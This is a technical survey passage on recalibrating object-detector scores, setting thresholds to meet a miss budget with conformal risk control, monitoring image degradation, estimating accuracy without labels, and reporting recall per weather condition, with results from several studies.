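### What recalibration can repair

Platt scaling and isotonic regression use labelled validation images to fit a mapping from a detector's scores to better calibrated probabilities, without changing the detector.

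Platt scaling first converts a score $s$ to a raw value between minus and plus infinity, then multiplies it by a factor $a$, adds a shift $b$, and converts the result back to a score:

$$s'=\sigma\!\left(a\ln\frac{s}{1-s}+b\right),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},\qquad a\ge0$$

A computer finds the values of $a$ and $b$ that minimise the average of

$$-\bigl(t\ln s'+(1-t)\ln(1-s')\bigr)$$

over the validation boxes. The target $t$ is 1 for a right box and 0 for a wrong one if the scores should match precision. Kuzucu and colleagues, whose scores should match how well a box fits its object, use the box's IoU instead. With $a=0.8$ and $b=-0.5$, for example, a score of 0.8 becomes 0.65 and a score of 0.5 becomes 0.38.

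Temperature scaling is the special case of Platt scaling with $b=0$ and $a=1/T$, so it always leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged. On clean Cityscapes images, Kuzucu and colleagues' Deformable DETR had a localisation-aware calibration error (LaECE₀) of 12.7% with their best version of temperature scaling and 9.6% with Platt scaling, which also fits the shift $b$.

Isotonic regression doesn't assume any particular formula. It only requires that a higher score never gets a lower probability. It starts by sorting the validation boxes by score and giving each box its target as a first estimate. Wherever an estimate is higher than the next one, it replaces both with their average, and it keeps merging neighbours until no estimate is higher than the one after it. Here is the procedure on six boxes:

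| Score | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (1) or wrong (0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After the first merge | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After the second merge | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |

A new box with a score of 0.6 would get a probability of 0.33. A box with a score of 0.8 would get a probability of 1, an absurd result that shows why the method needs far more than six validation boxes. Merging also creates ties, so the ranking among some boxes is lost. In one of Kuzucu and colleagues' tests on COCO, this lowered AP from 44.1 to 43.7.

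The next table gives their results for Deformable DETR, in percent. LRP combines missed objects, false boxes and poorly fitting boxes into one error. The researchers fitted the calibrators for the first two rows on clean Cityscapes images and for the last row on COCO images.

| Test images | LaECE₀, original | LaECE₀, Platt | LaECE₀, isotonic | LRP, original | LRP, isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
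| Cityscapes, clean | 20.3 | 9.6 | 9.0 | 57.2 | 56.8 |
| Foggy Cityscapes | 18.5 | 11.3 | 10.0 | 69.4 | 69.5 |
| Objects365 photographs | 16.4 | 17.0 | 17.2 | 72.0 | 72.0 |

In fog, isotonic regression nearly halved the calibration error but did not change LRP, which stayed about 12 points worse than on clear images. Isotonic regression changes only the scores of existing boxes, so it cannot recover a pedestrian who has no box. It could raise the score of a box just below the operating threshold, but lowering the threshold would have the same effect.

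Calibration got slightly worse on the Objects365 photographs, which Kuzucu and colleagues expect when images differ a lot from those used for fitting. Isotonic regression fitted on Objects365 raised the detector's D-ECE on COCO from 12.8% to 14.2%, while the same method fitted on COCO cut it to 1.3%. The fit held up better in fog, but the foggy images show the same kind of streets through the same camera as the images used for fitting. An operator who wants reliable scores at dusk should fit the calibrator on labelled dusk images if there are enough of them.

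A good detector with recalibrated scores can still miss many objects. Of the 14 detectors that Kuzucu and colleagues recalibrated with isotonic regression, Co-DETR had the lowest calibration error on clean COCO images, at 6.7%. It still missed 22.7% of the objects at its operating threshold.

### Choosing a threshold to meet a miss budget

Conformal risk control sets the operating threshold from the misses themselves. The user chooses a budget $\alpha$, such as 20%, and labels $n$ calibration images. For each possible threshold $\tau$, the evaluator works out what share of the objects in each image have no matching box scoring at least $\tau$, then averages these shares over the images to get $\hat R(\tau)$. The method picks the highest threshold that satisfies

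$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R(\tau)+\frac{1}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

The extra $1/(n+1)$ allows for the next image, which has no labels. At worst the detector misses everything in it, a loss of 1, so the left-hand side is the highest average loss that the $n+1$ images together could have. If that average is within the budget, and the new image is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$, then its expected loss is within the budget too. (The threshold itself depends on the calibration images, so a full proof compares it with the one that labels for all $n+1$ images would give. That threshold can only be the same or higher, so it misses at least as much, and its expected loss is still within $\alpha$.)

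The allowance matters most when there are few calibration images. For a budget of 20%, the average miss rate on those images can be up to 19.4% with 128 images and 11.1% with nine. With four, the detector must not miss anything in them.

The proof requires calibration and test images to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the $n+1$ images is equally likely. A random split of one collection meets this condition, but it fails when a detector is calibrated at noon and deployed at dusk. Taylor and colleagues point out that weather also persists for minutes at a time, so the images from a drive through fog are not random draws from a mixed collection. A version of the guarantee covers images that differ from the calibration set, but its bound loosens as the difference grows, and the size of that difference is unknown in practice.

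The budget is also an average over images and over possible calibration sets. If every image contained nine cars and one pedestrian, a detector could miss every pedestrian and still have a miss rate of 10%, well within the budget.

Taylor and colleagues tested the method with a budget of 20% and an unmodified YOLOv8x:

| Test images | Threshold | Objects missed | False alarms per image |
|---|---|---|---|
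| DAWN, fog | one for all weather | 25.1% | not given |
| DAWN, each weather type | one per type | 18.8% to 19.4% | 1.6 to 6.2 |
| BDD100K, night | set on clear days | 28% to 36% | not given |
| BDD100K, night | one per night condition | within 20% | 43 to 117 |

The single threshold for DAWN exceeded the budget on fog images in 98% of 200 random splits. The calibration set was mixed, so it met the method's condition for the mixture but not for fog alone.

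At night, the method stayed within its limit on missed objects but produced 43 false objects per frame, too many for a braking system to use. One reason may be that 11% to 18% of the objects had no matching box, even among boxes with a score of 0.001. If the night images are near the top of that range, the detector can miss few other objects before it reaches a 20% limit, so the threshold has to drop to scores where nearly every box is wrong. Wherever the detector leaves 11% of the objects without a box, no threshold can meet a 10% limit.

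Taylor and colleagues also chose thresholds to minimize total cost at a given $\lambda$ rather than to meet a miss budget. Using a separate threshold for each type of weather then made almost no difference, with costs between 0.98 and 1.03 times those of a single threshold. We would expect this if a given score means roughly the same probability in rain as in sunshine, because the same threshold would then be best in both, no matter how many more objects the detector misses in the rain.

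They plan to combine the two approaches by applying conformal risk control to $\lambda$ itself. The system would use the larger of the user's $\lambda$ and the $\lambda$ that the miss budget requires. They have not yet reported results, and the guarantee would still depend on knowing the weather. Their attempts to identify the weather from the camera image alone did not reliably pick out fog.

### Noticing that the image has degraded

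A simple sensor may be enough to show when a scene is too dark for the detector. Vinaykumar and Kamasani note that a drone can measure ambient light directly, so it could warn the operator when the light falls below the level its detector needs. They suggest a thermal camera for night searches, since it doesn't need light. The lamp-post camera could use a light meter to give the same low-light warning.

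Fog, noise and blur are harder to measure directly. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* describes a monitor that uses the detector's internal features. A small added network turns these features into a list of numbers for each image. During training, the researchers apply the same random sequence of degradations, such as blur followed by compression, to two different photographs. They train the network to give these two images similar lists, and to give different lists to images with different degradations. The network therefore learns to represent an image's degradation rather than its content.

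Averaging the lists for clean training images gives a reference point $\mu$. A new image with list $z$ gets the score

$$S=1-z\cdot\mu$$

where both lists have length 1, so that $S$ is 0 if they point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. The operator sets an alarm threshold on clean images, according to how many false warnings are acceptable. The detector's boxes play no part in the calculation, so the monitor also works on an image with no detections.

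The study tested the monitor on COCO images with the common corruptions. The table gives the AUROC for the monitor on YOLOv10 and for a signal based on the confidence scores of another detector, RetinaNet. The AUROC here is the chance that a randomly chosen corrupted image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one.

| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degradation monitor | 0.886 | 0.897 | 0.898 | 0.953 | 0.971 |
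| Confidence scores | 0.529 | 0.569 | 0.615 | 0.697 | 0.777 |

At the mildest level of corruption, the confidence scores were barely better than chance at distinguishing corrupted images from clean ones. No other signal based on a detector's output scored above 0.777 at the strongest level. According to the study, this is because such signals depend on detections, which severe degradation can remove.

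The monitor did less well on real weather. Its AUROC ranged from 0.642 to 0.973 across three driving datasets with heavy snow, dense fog and heavy rain, and was higher when the monitor's training included synthetic weather. These tests compared only clear weather with bad weather, so they don't show how it would do at dusk.

The study describes the monitor's score as a warning that conditions have changed, not a calibrated prediction of errors, since a detector can work well on some degraded images and fail on clean ones. A car could slow down or a drone operator could switch sensors in response to a warning, but the warning wouldn't show whether the detector is failing or what its current miss rate is.

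### Estimating accuracy without labels

A system with calibrated probabilities can estimate some of its errors without labels. Taylor and colleagues add up $1-p$ over the kept boxes to estimate the number of false alarms. For kept boxes with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the estimate is 0.7 false alarms. By the same reasoning, one could add up $p$ over the discarded boxes to estimate how many real objects the threshold removed. Fifty discarded boxes with a probability of 0.02 each would give an estimate of one. But neither sum includes objects that never had a matching box, and these made up more than a tenth of the objects in Taylor and colleagues' tests.

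*Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability* (Yoo, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) estimates a detector's mAP on unlabelled images from the overlapping boxes it produces before non-maximum suppression. The method calculates two quantities for each image and averages them over a set of images.

The first, consistency, concerns final boxes with low scores. For each one, the method measures how closely the box matches the smallest rectangle enclosing all the raw boxes that overlap it. A close match turned out to indicate poorer detection, which Yoo and colleagues attribute to the detector repeatedly placing low-scoring boxes on the same spot although no object is there. The second, reliability, is roughly the share of raw boxes that have high scores and overlap a high-scoring final box, and it rises with mAP.

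A linear formula then turns the two averages, $\bar S^{C}$ for consistency and $\bar S^{R}$ for reliability, into an estimate:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{mAP}}=w_0+w_1\,\bar S^{C}+w_2\,\bar S^{R}$$

To find the weights, Yoo and colleagues needed some labelled images on which the detector does well and others on which it does badly. They created these by applying ten of the common corruptions at five severities to existing datasets, which produced mAP values from near 0 to about 40. They held out one dataset at a time to test the formula.

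The table compares their method with two others. One uses the average confidence of the boxes, and the other, box stability, measures how far the boxes move when the detector randomly switches off part of its internal features. The figures are root mean squared errors in points of mAP, averaged over four detectors and two ways of altering the training images.

| Method | Vehicles | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
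| Average confidence | 9.27 | 6.03 |
| Box stability | 6.94 | 6.22 |
| Consistency and reliability | 4.61 | 3.57 |

Average confidence alone is a poor guide to how much accuracy a detector has lost. Its error was twice the new method's for vehicles and about 1.7 times the new method's for pedestrians. With one RetinaNet and the corrupted training images, its estimate was off by 14.2 points, when most values were below 40.

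The better estimates have limits too. The held-out images were ordinary photographs from a new dataset, without added corruption, so the figures mostly show how well the method works in a new place. When Yoo and colleagues looked at each severity separately, the errors grew as the corruption got stronger. The method also estimates mAP, which can't be converted to the miss rate at a fixed threshold, and it needs a batch of images, 250 in these tests. The operator of the lamp-post camera might learn from it that the detector did badly over a whole evening, but not whether someone is standing in the street now.

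### What to report for each condition

An operator therefore still needs test results from labelled images of each condition. Vinaykumar and Kamasani propose that a report on a search-and-rescue detector should include at least the following:

- Recall in each named condition, such as night or smoke, at the threshold the system will actually use. A single average over all conditions would hide the fact that YOLOv11 found 86% of the people in rain on SARD and none in low light.
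- A measure that covers all thresholds, such as AP50, so that readers can tell low scores from absent boxes.
- For blur and rain, the size of the images and of the people in pixels. The strongest motion blur left recall at 33% to 48% on SARD but at 0.3% or less on HERIDAL. Most people in both datasets were of similar size in pixels, but the blur was 16 pixels long in the SARD images and 100 in the much larger HERIDAL ones.
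- Precision, because a condition such as glare also adds false boxes.
- The effect of any fix on all the other conditions and on real images. Extra training on darkened images raised Faster R-CNN's average recall under the other corruptions by 3.7 points but lowered RT-DETR's by 4.3.

Calibration error isn't on their list, but anyone who acts on the scores needs it. The report should give ECE over the kept detections for each condition, say whether the scores are too high or too low, and state how many detections were used. In the strongest dust, YOLOv11 found only about 64 of the 1,097 people in SARD. If its scores were perfectly calibrated and spread evenly from its threshold of 0.30 to 1, it would have kept about 100 boxes, and with bins 0.1 wide its measured ECE would average 0.09 by chance alone. In rain, where it found about 940 people, the same calculation gives 0.02. A reader who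 saw only these two values would wrongly conclude that dust had made calibration worse.

A recall of zero should be reported with the number of people in the test images. Vinaykumar and Kamasani estimate uncertainty by resampling their test images, but if the detector found nobody, every resample gives zero and the method shows no uncertainty. A common rule of thumb puts the upper 95% limit on recall at 3 divided by the number of people, if detections of different people are independent. That is about 0.3% for the 1,097 people in SARD and 0.9% for the 337 in HERIDAL.

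The report should state what share of the objects had no matching box at any score, as Taylor and colleagues do. Lowering the threshold can recover the other missed objects, though it also produces more false alarms. Detecting the objects with no matching box requires a better detector, another sensor or more light.
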